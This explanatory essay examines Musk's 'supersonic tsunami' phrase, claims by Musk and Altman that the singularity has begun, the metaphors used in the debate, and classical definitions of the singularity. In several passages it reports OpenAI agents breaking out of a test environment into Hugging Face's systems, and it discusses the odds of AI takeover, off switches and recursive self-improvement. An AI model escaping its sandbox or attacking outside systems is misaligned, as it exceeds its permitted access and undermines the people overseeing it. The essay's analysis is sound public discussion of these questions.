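# Is AI a "supersonic tsunami", and has the singularity begun?

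## Who says the singularity has begun?

The singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so far beyond human minds, that the old rules for predicting it fail. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined the term in 1993. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted human-level artificial intelligence around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045. Both men were writing about the future, but in 2026 some heads of AI companies began to describe the singularity as already happening. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, said in January that we are in the singularity. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said the same in July. Between those two statements, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, placed humanity in the singularity's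 "foothills". Musk has also used the phrase "supersonic tsunami" since at least July 2025, first for AI and later for AI and robots together.

### Some basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, a computer processes vast amounts of data and adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit. ChatGPT and its rivals mostly use large language models, which take in text and produce more of it. In a University of Sydney article replying to Altman, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter stress that the weights are fixed by the time anyone uses such a model.

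An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to pursue a task over many steps. In a second University of Sydney (2026) article, Riemer and Peter describe how an agent works as a language model running in a loop. Software outside the model stores the goal and feeds it back to the model on every cycle, and the model works out the next step.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Both are distinct from the singularity, and some people who say the singularity has begun also say that AGI or superintelligence has not arrived.

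### From "tsunami" to "singularity"

In June 2025, Musk spoke of a "tsunami of AI" in a talk at Y Combinator, a Californian firm that funds start-ups. eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts $30 Trillion From Tesla's Robots, Calls AI 'Supersonic Tsunami'* (2025) reports that by the end of July he was calling it a "supersonic tsunami". He was appearing by video at a party of Tesla owners in San Mateo, California, and said he had never seen any technology advance as fast as AI. The $30 trillion comes from the same talk, in which he predicted a billion humanoid robots a year at a guessed $30,000 each. eWeek also notes that such gatherings often serve as roadshows for small investors, who hold more than 40% of Tesla's shares. Musk's remark about AI may still be true, but he made it while promoting Tesla.

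That autumn Musk used the phrase again on Joe Rogan's podcast. In *Elon Musk Predicts AI 'Tsunami' Will Purge Desk Jobs*, Alleyne (2025) quotes him predicting that AI would take over purely digital jobs "like lightning", while cooking, farming and other physical work would last much longer.

The singularity claim comes from *Moonshots*, the podcast of the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Musk recorded a long interview with Diamandis and his co-host Dave Blundin on 22 December 2025, and it was released on 6 January 2026. People often quote two lines from it as one: Musk's description of AI and robotics as the supersonic tsunami, and the statement that we are in the singularity. The transcript of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline* (2026) shows that the episode's opening trailer joined them. The Singju Post's fuller transcript (2026) shows that the two remarks are far apart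 in the conversation itself and respond to different points.

Musk used the phrase "supersonic tsunami" while discussing jobs and how people would live once machines did the work. He said it after Diamandis remarked that there was no on-off switch and that the change was "coming and accelerating". Musk granted that the phrase was maybe a little alarming, but thought the alarm useful as a wake-up call. Fortune (2026) based its report on this part of the interview and on his subsequent advice not to bother saving for retirement, because in 10 or 20 years it would not matter.

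The other line comes some minutes later. Blundin had said that nobody could predict how this would unfold, because AI would be improving itself at an accelerating pace. Musk agreed, saying "it's called singularity for a reason" and that he did not know what happens after the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which light cannot escape. When Diamandis asked for his timeline, Musk answered, "We're in the singularity."

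Musk gave no formal argument that the singularity had begun, but the surrounding conversation offers some reasons. These include the unpredictability that Blundin had raised and Musk's own surprise at developments, which he said blow his mind, sometimes several times a week. He also expected AGI in 2026 and, by 2030, AI more intelligent than all humans combined. He thought better algorithms alone could make a model of a given file size about a hundred times more intelligent. With better computers and bigger budgets as well, he expected roughly tenfold improvement a year for the foreseeable future. None of this gives a listener a way to check whether the singularity had begun. He compared the situation to being at the top of a roller coaster "when you're about to go", which fits something about to happen better than something under way. Later in the same interview, he conceded that AI could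 not yet do rocket engineering, though he thought it probably would within a year.

Musk discussed AI with Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January, and again with Diamandis in March. According to the published summary of the March conversation, Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026), Musk said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, is already happening, and that humans are gradually dropping out of the process. This is a stronger claim than any he had made in December. But the summary also gives the "end of 2024" as the date for full automation, more than a year before the recording, so it is a poor guide to his exact words.

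Hassabis made his "foothills" remark in May at I/O, Google's developer conference. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports it alongside bolder statements by Musk and Altman. Google co-founder Sergey Brin also thought humanity appeared to be approaching the singularity, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*.

In July, declarations from Musk and Altman came within days of each other. On 22 July Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity." He was replying to another user's list of recent events, which Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* reproduces. Most of the list was mathematics: progress on a problem of Paul Erdős about primitive sets, a refutation of the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture by an internal OpenAI model, and a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The rest was hacking. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had announced that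 its Project Glasswing had found many previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Week places Musk's post a few weeks before Altman's remark. Wallstreetcn puts them three days apart, which must be closer, since the list includes the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI disclosed that only on 21 July. The list is impressive evidence of what AI can do, but it contains nothing about AI improving itself.

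Altman made the claim on 25 July on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode that its host, Morse (2026), lists in *Sam Altman* as "How to Start a Startup". The singularity came up as part of what motivates him. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said that he and his colleagues had talked about it over lunch a decade earlier without being serious, but that he was now living in it, had been waiting for it all his life, and expected it to be "hugely positive". He added, "This is the moment," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

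The reporters had to supply their own definitions of the singularity, and these differed. ABC News defined it as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez as AI that surpasses humans. IBTimes UK combined the two and added that the improvement must outrun people's ability to predict or control it. In the quoted remarks, Altman does not commit himself to any of these definitions. He also said that no one moment is the tipping point, and Wallstreetcn reports him as calling progress gradual and not explosive, so "the moment" must refer to an extended period. The claim was also older than the headlines suggested. In June 2025, Altman had already written in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that we were past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. Fortune (2025) explains that insiders use "takeoff" to mean the moment when AI begins to improve itself.

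### Three claims under one word

Someone who says we are in the singularity may mean that change is very fast, that it is accelerating, or that we have already crossed a threshold. People confuse these claims, but change can be fast without accelerating, and it can accelerate long before it reaches a threshold. Measuring progress over one period is enough to show speed, while showing acceleration requires comparing at least two periods. To show that we have crossed a threshold, someone has to define it beforehand.

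| Speaker | Change is very fast | Change is getting faster | A threshold is behind us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Yes | Yes, by way of self-improvement | Yes (January and July 2026) |
| Diamandis | Yes | Yes, in so many words | Yes (January 2026) |
| Altman | Implied | Not in his reported podcast remarks | Yes (July 2026) |
| Hassabis | Implied | Not in the "foothills" remark | Not the main one |
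| Brin | Implied | Not in his reported remark | No, approaching it |

Musk's place in the middle column is less secure than his vocabulary suggests. Tenfold growth a year is enormous, with a doubling about every 3.6 months, but if the rate stays at tenfold, the doubling time never shrinks, so growth isn't accelerating in that strict sense. Much the same applies to what he told Diamandis about humanoid robots, whose usefulness he called a "triple exponential", the product of improving software, chips and dexterity. Multiplying three exponentials with steady rates gives one steeper exponential, also with a steady rate. Only the further element he called recursive, robots building robots, could shorten the doubling time, and he granted that this was not happening yet. His case for acceleration therefore rests on AI improving AI. He assented to that idea in December when Blundin put it to him,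 and by March, if the summary is right, he was asserting it outright.

Hassabis is the hardest to place. Foothills are part of a mountain range, so his remark could mean that the singularity has begun. But the word "singularity" normally refers to the heights, so it seems fairer to read him as saying that it is near than to count him with Musk and Altman.

Musk and Altman agree on the third claim, that the singularity has begun, but both have placed greater advances in AI still ahead. Musk said that we were in the singularity in the same conversation in which he forecast AGI for the following year. According to IBTimes UK, Altman predicted in 2025 that AI would exceed human intelligence across the board by 2030. So the threshold they say we have crossed can hardly be the arrival of machines that surpass us at everything. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket also separated the two ideas,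 giving OpenAI only an 11% chance, at the time of Altman's remark, of announcing AGI by the end of the year. Musk and Altman seem to mean some other threshold, perhaps the start of self-improvement or the loss of any ability to predict what comes next.

The third claim is also the one that critics object to. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complains in The Week that none of the executives has defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he goes through several definitions and finds that the present meets none of them. Riemer and Peter, of the University of Sydney, say the singularity requires machines that repeatedly improve themselves and that exceed human intelligence, and they see neither in the systems that Altman sells. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that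 even the models that attacked Hugging Face were not setting their own goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, do not accept that the singularity has begun either. Both have warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, so the doubters are not only people who think the technology overrated. James Barrat, whose book *Our Final Invention* (2013) gave a similar warning, does accept that the singularity has begun.

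## What do the metaphors claim?

Neither Musk nor Altman has defined the singularity, but both have described it with metaphors. Calling AI a tsunami, for example, implies that it is fast, unstoppable and nobody's fault, and each of those claims may be true or false. The table lists what five metaphors from the debate imply if taken literally.

| Image | Speed | Size | Warning | Reversible? | Who is responsible? |
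|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic tsunami | Faster than sound | Swamps everything on the coast | None | No | Nobody |
| Event horizon | No claim | No claim | None at the crossing | No, by definition | No claim |
| Takeoff | Fast and getting faster | No claim | The length of the runway | Only up to a certain speed | The pilot |
| Foothills | Walking pace | Much greater heights ahead | Plenty, with the peaks in view | Yes | The walkers |
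| Explosion | Almost instant | Huge compared with the trigger | Little or none | No | Whoever set it off |

People who use these phrases don't necessarily mean all of this, but reading them literally shows which parts of an image fit AI and which are there only because they belong to the image.

### The tsunami

No tsunami on Earth can be supersonic, because the oceans aren't deep enough. A tsunami's speed is the square root of gravity times the depth of the water, √(gh). Over an ocean 4,000 metres deep, that is √(9.81 × 4,000), or 198 metres per second (about 710 km/h). Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, and a tsunami would need water about 12,000 metres deep (343² ÷ 9.81) to match it. The deepest ocean trench goes down about 10,900 metres.

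Musk was exaggerating, but "supersonic" does add something to "tsunami". People can't hear a supersonic object until it reaches them, so the phrase, read literally, means that AI will hit us without warning. People often get warning of an ordinary tsunami, because the earthquake's seismic waves travel through rock far faster than the tsunami crosses the ocean. Those on distant coasts may have hours to evacuate.

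The formula also shows that a tsunami slows down as the water gets shallower, to about 36 km/h at a depth of 10 metres, though it is much taller by then. So the image suggests speed and size but not acceleration. Musk was more specific about size in his 2025 talk at Y Combinator. According to the paraphrase in Founderboat's *Elon Musk CEO Tesla / SpaceX / xAI* (2025), he compared reforming the government to cleaning a beach before a wave thousands of feet high arrives. The paraphrase also has him expecting AI, if all went well, to make the economy more than ten times larger, a prediction that economists could at least check.

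The claim that there was no warning fits badly with two decades of public forecasts, though some of them may turn out badly wrong. In 2005, Kurzweil gave his date for human-level AI. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, expected systems that "can figure out novel insights" in 2026 and thought that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis expected AGI around 2030, or perhaps 2029, and wanted governments and economists to use the time to prepare. The warnings have also become more alarming. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports a November lecture in which Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a chance of maybe 20% that AI would end normal life for his listeners within a year.

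Model releases also give warning, since each one shows outsiders what AI can now do, but the time between them is shrinking. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* cites Forbes data showing that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model and 73 to the one after. In 2026 the gap averaged about 60 days. Frequent releases leave less time to react to each model, but they don't prove that capabilities are growing faster, because companies choose when to give a model a new number. Releases also give no warning about models that a company is still testing, as Hugging Face found out in July.

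The best case for Musk's word "supersonic" comes from people inside the AI companies. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies signed a public statement calling for the means to slow AI development if necessary. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the signatures and comments. Stephanie Chan of Google, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that its speed surprises her every few months, however often she updates her predictions. Her colleague Matthew Rahtz has evaluated AI capabilities for three years and still found the recent pace shocking. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes Vinge's 1993 prediction that the singularity's triggering event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved".

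People have had plenty of warning that powerful AI was coming, but much less about which abilities would arrive when. "Supersonic", which implies no warning at all, is therefore wrong about the general trend but partly right about specific abilities. Musk defended the phrase as a wake-up call, which makes sense only if there is still time to act.

### The event horizon

Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can come back. For a black hole that does not rotate, the horizon's radius is 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and c the speed of light. That is about 3 kilometres for the mass of the Sun. The horizon is not a solid surface. Replying to Aranoff, a reader who doubted that one could speak of the inside of a black hole, *Science News* explained that a distant observer never sees a falling person cross the horizon, but the person does cross it. If the black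 hole is massive enough, that person feels nothing unusual when crossing. Near a small one, the difference in gravity between head and feet would kill the person well before they reached the horizon.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, used this in 2026 to argue that we may be unable to tell when we enter the singularity. The Week reports that he compared entering it to gliding over the horizon and being cut off from the rest of the universe for good, while "everything still seems the same as before". He did not claim that we had already entered it.

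Altman did claim that we are past the event horizon, and his 2025 essay adds at once that things are less weird than one might expect. Under this metaphor, ordinary life is not evidence against him. Startling news isn't either, since, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, anyone who thinks the change is gradual can treat each new capability as another sign of it. If dull and astonishing months both fit the claim, nobody living through them can refute it. Astronomers can estimate a black hole's mass from outside and calculate where its horizon lies, but nobody has a formula like that for AI.

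The "no return" part is easier to test. OpenAI shut down the models that had attacked Hugging Face. Marcus, quoted in The Week, says we could switch AI off if we wanted to, and the technology executive Robert Szczerba sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. But Shivam reports that James Barrat cites the same attack as proof that AI has "slipped from our control", and Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer who signed the July statement, wrote that AI has no off switch that anyone can simply flip. Shutting down one group of models doesn't show that people could halt the whole industry, which would take an agreement among rival companies and governments.

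Musk used "event horizon" to make a different claim, that we can't know what comes next. In physics, a horizon does hide the inside from people outside. But the equations still describe what happens to someone who has crossed it, and they fail only at the singularity in the centre. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* compares the result there to dividing by zero. The claims that we can't go back and that we can't predict what comes next therefore need separate evidence.

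### Takeoff, foothills and explosion

"Takeoff" suggests a definite moment and someone at the controls. Before an aircraft takes off, its pilots calculate the speed above which they can no longer stop on the remaining runway. AI researchers argue mainly about how quickly the climb would follow. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, places Altman among those who expect a slow, or at least fairly slow, takeoff.

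But Altman's own essay makes it hard to say when the takeoff began. He describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Any exponential looks that way from every point, because if something doubles every year, the coming year always adds about as much as all the years before it combined. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argued in Live Science that the feeling of having reached a critical point is no evidence of one, because people would have it anywhere on the curve. Altman does give a better test. He writes that progress would be quite different if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month, which means working 10 or 120 times as fast. By that test, the takeoff he announced had barely begun, since the scientists he had heard from claimed speedups of two or three times, and he called AI's contribution to AI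 research a "larval" form of self-improvement.

Hassabis admitted to Axios that he had chosen some "a little bit provocative" terms because he wanted people to take AGI more seriously. Even so, "foothills" is the mildest of the five images, since people in foothills can see the mountains, choose their pace and turn back. His other remarks were similarly mild. He called the coming year of AI agents a practice run and described the self-improvement he saw as "soft", meaning that coding agents made engineers more productive. The image's weakness is that foothills can go on for a long way, so it is a forecast only because he attaches a date for AGI to it.

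The explosion metaphor has a more precise meaning, at least in the version given by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI. In his comment on the July statement, he compared AI that creates better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction that reaches a critical point. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom causes, on average, k others to split, so after n rounds the number splitting has changed by a factor of kⁿ. The reaction dies out if k stays below 1 and grows if k stays above it. If 1,000 atoms split at the start, fewer than one splits in the 80th round when k is 0.9, but about two million do when k is 1.1. For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible, which is much harder to measure than neutrons. The comparison also allows for control, since engineers run nuclear reactors by holding k at 1. Explosions also end, usually because the fuel burns up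 or flies apart.

### Who is making the wave?

The most serious objection to the tsunami metaphor is that AI, unlike a tsunami, is the work of people, including Musk, who choose to fund companies, train models and release them. Describing the result as a natural disaster makes it sound as if the only sensible response is to get out of the way. According to *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, the phrase "refugee flood" similarly suggests that the flood needs stemming, and so makes fences seem the natural answer. Musk accompanied his metaphor with advice to stop worrying about retirement savings. That advice is about how to live with AI, and doesn't address whether companies should build it more slowly.

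Critics of the industry emphasize human responsibility, which the metaphors leave out. Marcus says greed is the main thing keeping us from switching AI off. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed the Hugging Face attack on incompetence in isolating the test environment. Christiano, though alarmed, also treats speed as a decision. He told his audience that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make the odds of an AI takeover about even.

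The industry replies that competition leaves each company little choice. Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and many of the other signatories agree. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that a company wins the market if it races while its rival slows down, and loses the market if it slows down while its rival races. Each therefore races whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both slowed. Money adds to the pressure, as Axios attributes about 40% of the American stock market's value to the AI story. Competition from China adds to it too, because Chinese companies are closing the gap with models that anyone can download. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thinks that American companies could agree among themselves quite easily and that the rivalry with China is the larger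 danger. He compares it to the Manhattan Project testing the first atomic bomb despite a fear of igniting the atmosphere, though the physicists' calculations had ruled that out before the test.

This reply explains why companies race, but it doesn't show that the race is beyond human control. Gao wrote that nobody is willing to stop alone, which describes a choice, and in the next sentence he called for everyone to slow down together. Governments can change that choice by making sure that companies that slow down don't simply lose to those that keep going. A company can also pause work on its own, as OpenAI did with some of its training after the Hugging Face attack.

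The prisoner's dilemma is also probably the wrong model if the danger is as great as Gao believes. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by racing even when its rival has stopped. But a company that believed racing threatened everyone's survival, including the winner's, would prefer to stop if it were sure the others had stopped too. Inspections might give it that assurance without much need for punishment. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, seems to have this in mind when he writes that coordination becomes possible once people in China, America and the companies see that the rest also want to slow down. Companies that don't share Gao's fears would still need a stronger reason to stop.

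### Does the wording change anyone's mind?

The best-known experiments on this question are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both groups saw the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. Readers of the beast version were more inclined to propose catching and jailing criminals, and readers of the virus version to propose dealing with causes such as poverty and poor education. When the researchers asked what had influenced them most, people pointed to the statistics and ignored the metaphor.

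Four online experiments followed. In the first, with 347 participants, changing the single word "beast" to "virus" changed participants' answers. In the second, 312 participants thought of a synonym for one of the two words and then read a report without the metaphor. Their answers did not differ by word, so having the word in mind was not enough to produce the effect. In the last two, with 185 and 190 participants, a metaphor at the start of the report affected which aspect of the problem participants chose to investigate, but a metaphor at the end did not. If the same holds for AI, a phrase like "supersonic tsunami" would have the most effect in a headline or a trailer.

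Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, did not find the effect. They followed up a later version of the study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, in which Thibodeau and Boroditsky had asked people to choose from a list of policies. Steen and colleagues added a neutral text that called crime simply "a problem". They also tested a version without phrases that might support either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened", and in two of their four experiments they asked for people's views both before and after reading. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. The first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. They calculated that they needed at least 967 people to detect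 a small effect, so they made the fourth experiment large enough to do so, and still found none.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky later replicated their result in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, so the dispute is not settled. But a team with better controls and a large sample did not find the effect, which suggests it is small or depends on details of the text.

Research on AI itself is just as mixed. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) found that people supported some rights for AI more readily when the wording introduced them indirectly, for example by stating that no one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 815 people read passages about AI, some of which described it in human terms. The human terms made no substantial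 difference to people's views, though the study could not rule out an effect from years of exposure. A separate text about the dangers of AI did change their views. None of these experiments tested the tsunami metaphor, but they suggest that Musk's listeners are more likely to respond to what he says about their jobs and savings than to the metaphor itself.

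## What does "singularity" mean?

"Singularity" is a metaphor too, but unlike "supersonic tsunami" it has several written definitions. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity, as 1/x does at x = 0. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that in arguments about technology, the function is the rate of progress. Hardly anyone expects that rate to become literally infinite, so each writer must say what would break down instead, and their answers differ.

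### The founding texts

The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer, seems to have been the first to use the word this way. The evidence is a 1958 tribute by his friend Stanisław Ulam, quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and human life were changing ever faster and seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could no longer go on as we know them. Ulam was paraphrasing, so the exact words may be his own. The passage doesn't mention intelligent machines, but later writers have read them into it. For example, Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes von Neumann's singularity as one in which machines could improve their own design.

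In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected that people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His definition is stricter than his argument needs, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could also start the explosion. He also assumed that each improvement would make the next one possible, which others dispute.

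Vinge defines the singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded" and we can no longer predict what will happen. He thought the cause would be greater-than-human intelligence, which might come from AI, from a computer network that "wakes up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvements to the human brain. It would speed up all progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences. Vinge therefore accepted Good's explosion and added that people could not predict what would follow it. He knew this problem as a novelist, because science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully kept arriving at things they could not imagine. He saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches" that people would never properly absorb.

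He also distinguished a weakly superhuman mind, which would be like ours but much faster, from a strongly superhuman one, which would have insights that extra speed alone could never give us. A dog, similarly, would probably not reach human insights by thinking for a thousand years. The distinction matters for his claim about prediction because we might still understand what a fast but human-like mind wanted, even if we couldn't keep up with it.

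Kurzweil argues that progress keeps getting faster because people use each generation of technology to build the next, which he calls accelerating returns. He expects the result to be a merger of people with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his prediction that merging with AI will raise "our effective intelligence a billion fold". He expects this increase, about 30 doublings, 16 years after human-level AI, so AI that merely matches us is not yet his singularity. Good, by contrast, described machines that leave people behind. Vinge allowed for both outcomes, and thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than building AI from scratch.

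### Where the meanings conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, complained that people were mashing these ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, to which he assigned Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which let us predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. Vinge's event horizon school holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only someone equally smart could know what such a mind would do. The intelligence explosion school, where he placed Good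 and himself, holds that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. Its strong claim is that each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process would quickly reach superintelligence before hitting any physical limit.

According to Yudkowsky, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives long before then, this forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim that nobody can predict what happens afterwards. The forecast also assumes that engineering will continue at a human pace, whereas in an intelligence explosion it would speed up to the pace of transistors.

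His labels fit claims better than people, since Vinge argued for both the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The strong event horizon claim seems overstated. Yudkowsky illustrates it by saying that to predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, you would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator who couldn't predict any of its moves could still predict that it would beat the local club champion. Similarly, a superhuman AI's methods might surprise us while its results remained fairly predictable.

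Each idea could also come true without the others. Steady exponential progress could continue for decades without any machine designing its successor. A company might build a mind that nobody could understand and then find the next improvement far harder, which would be an event horizon without an intelligence explosion. Or AI might improve itself repeatedly, but slowly enough for people to predict its course.

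### Altman's gentle version

The last of these possibilities is close to what Altman describes in "The Gentle Singularity", where he writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He expects people to find living through it "impressive but manageable", and to still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. In his account, each new AI ability amazes people, then becomes routine, and they soon expect more.

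Altman describes several loops that drive the process. In one, which he calls "larval" self-improvement, AI helps researchers make better AI. He says this differs from an AI rewriting its own code without help. In another, the money that AI earns pays for data centres, which run more AI. People might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity. He says the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar's worth of electricity would cover about 29,000 queries.

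A feedback loop can produce gradual change if each cycle takes a long time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or expands chip production. The software loop is the quickest, since it involves only training new models, and the production loop is the slowest, since it involves building factories. Altman's description most resembles the "full-stack" explosion, which needs all three loops.

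His essay is less consistent about the event horizon it says we have passed. If the horizon hides the future, the essay's predictions for 2026 and 2027 make no sense. A horizon also rules out going back, yet in July 2026 Altman called the present a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another", according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’*. Marcus calls the essay self-contradictory, and he seems to be right on this point.

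The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacks the word "gentle". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* he accuses Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be. He is objecting to the forecast, not the definition, since a gradual process can also end in disaster. Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel move further from the classical meaning in "The Singularity Is Not What It Seems", published in *The Atlantic* in 2026. They see signs of a singularity that people have made through their own incentives, money and rivalry. "It's not God in the machine; it's us," they write. A singularity in this sense no longer seems to require a superhuman mind.

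### Begun or happened?

The Nation (2026) quotes Musk as placing us in "the very early stages of the singularity" and Altman as saying in 2016 that "the merge has begun". Neither statement means that the singularity has happened, because a process can begin long before it reaches its threshold.

If "singularity" means accelerating change, it has begun, but it began long before computers. In Yudkowsky's summary of that school, change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. For Good and Vinge, the singularity itself begins only when superhuman intelligence arrives. Vinge said that as it approached, automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever sooner. He also said that if no singularity were coming, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the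 increasingly complex work of designing it.

Few others have said what evidence would count against their claims. The tests below are inferences from the definitions. Each sense of "singularity" has one test for evidence in favour and one for evidence against.

| Sense | It has begun if | It has not begun if |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's end of human affairs as we know them | Institutions such as paid work stop functioning and nobody can restore them | Those institutions absorb AI as they absorbed electricity |
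| Good's intelligence explosion | An AI designs a better AI without human help, and that one does the same | Progress stops whenever human researchers step back |
| Vinge's limit of prediction | AI outthinks every expert, and forecasting methods that used to work fail in many fields at once | Good forecasters see as far ahead as they did before |
| Kurzweil's merger | People with brain–computer links outthink everyone without them | Such links only restore abilities that people have lost |
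| Altman's gentle singularity | Each generation of AI measurably shortens the work of making the next | AI writes more of the code, but better models take as long to make as ever |

### Two awkward cases

The Industrial Revolution meets some of these definitions. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that it was the singularity, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He wrote that technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses failed to foresee, people's lives changed profoundly and bewilderingly, and the old limits of space and time fell away. The New Atlantis quotes other items on his checklist, including the fusion of people with machines and vast, inhuman systems for processing information, such as the self-regulating market. Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell took a slightly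 different view in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. They argued that the singularity began two centuries ago and that AI is a further stage of the same long revolution, which implies that the singularity is still under way.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, replies in effect that no past transition was a strict singularity, because people eventually governed each one through new norms and institutions. The disagreement is mostly about what "singularity" means. A farm labourer born in 1750 could fairly have said that human affairs as he knew them did not continue, which is a singularity in von Neumann's sense. But steam engines did not design better steam engines, so Good and Vinge would not have counted the Industrial Revolution as one.

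Altman's sense is harder to distinguish from the Industrial Revolution, which was also gradual and had its own feedback loops. Profits paid for new factories, and machine tools were used to make more machine tools. Altman himself cites it as a good example of people finding new things to do. Without the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, his description would fit the nineteenth century nearly as well as the twenty-first, so the claim that something new has begun depends on that loop.

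An AI could plausibly beat every human at mathematics and still be unable to run a household. Telling the Future notes OpenAI's announcement that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, while Riemer and Peter say in The Week that AI is still "hopeless" at some things any child can do. In the same article, Bostrom compares today's AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because it does not keep learning. That would be a handicap in running a household, where much of the work depends on knowing the people in it.

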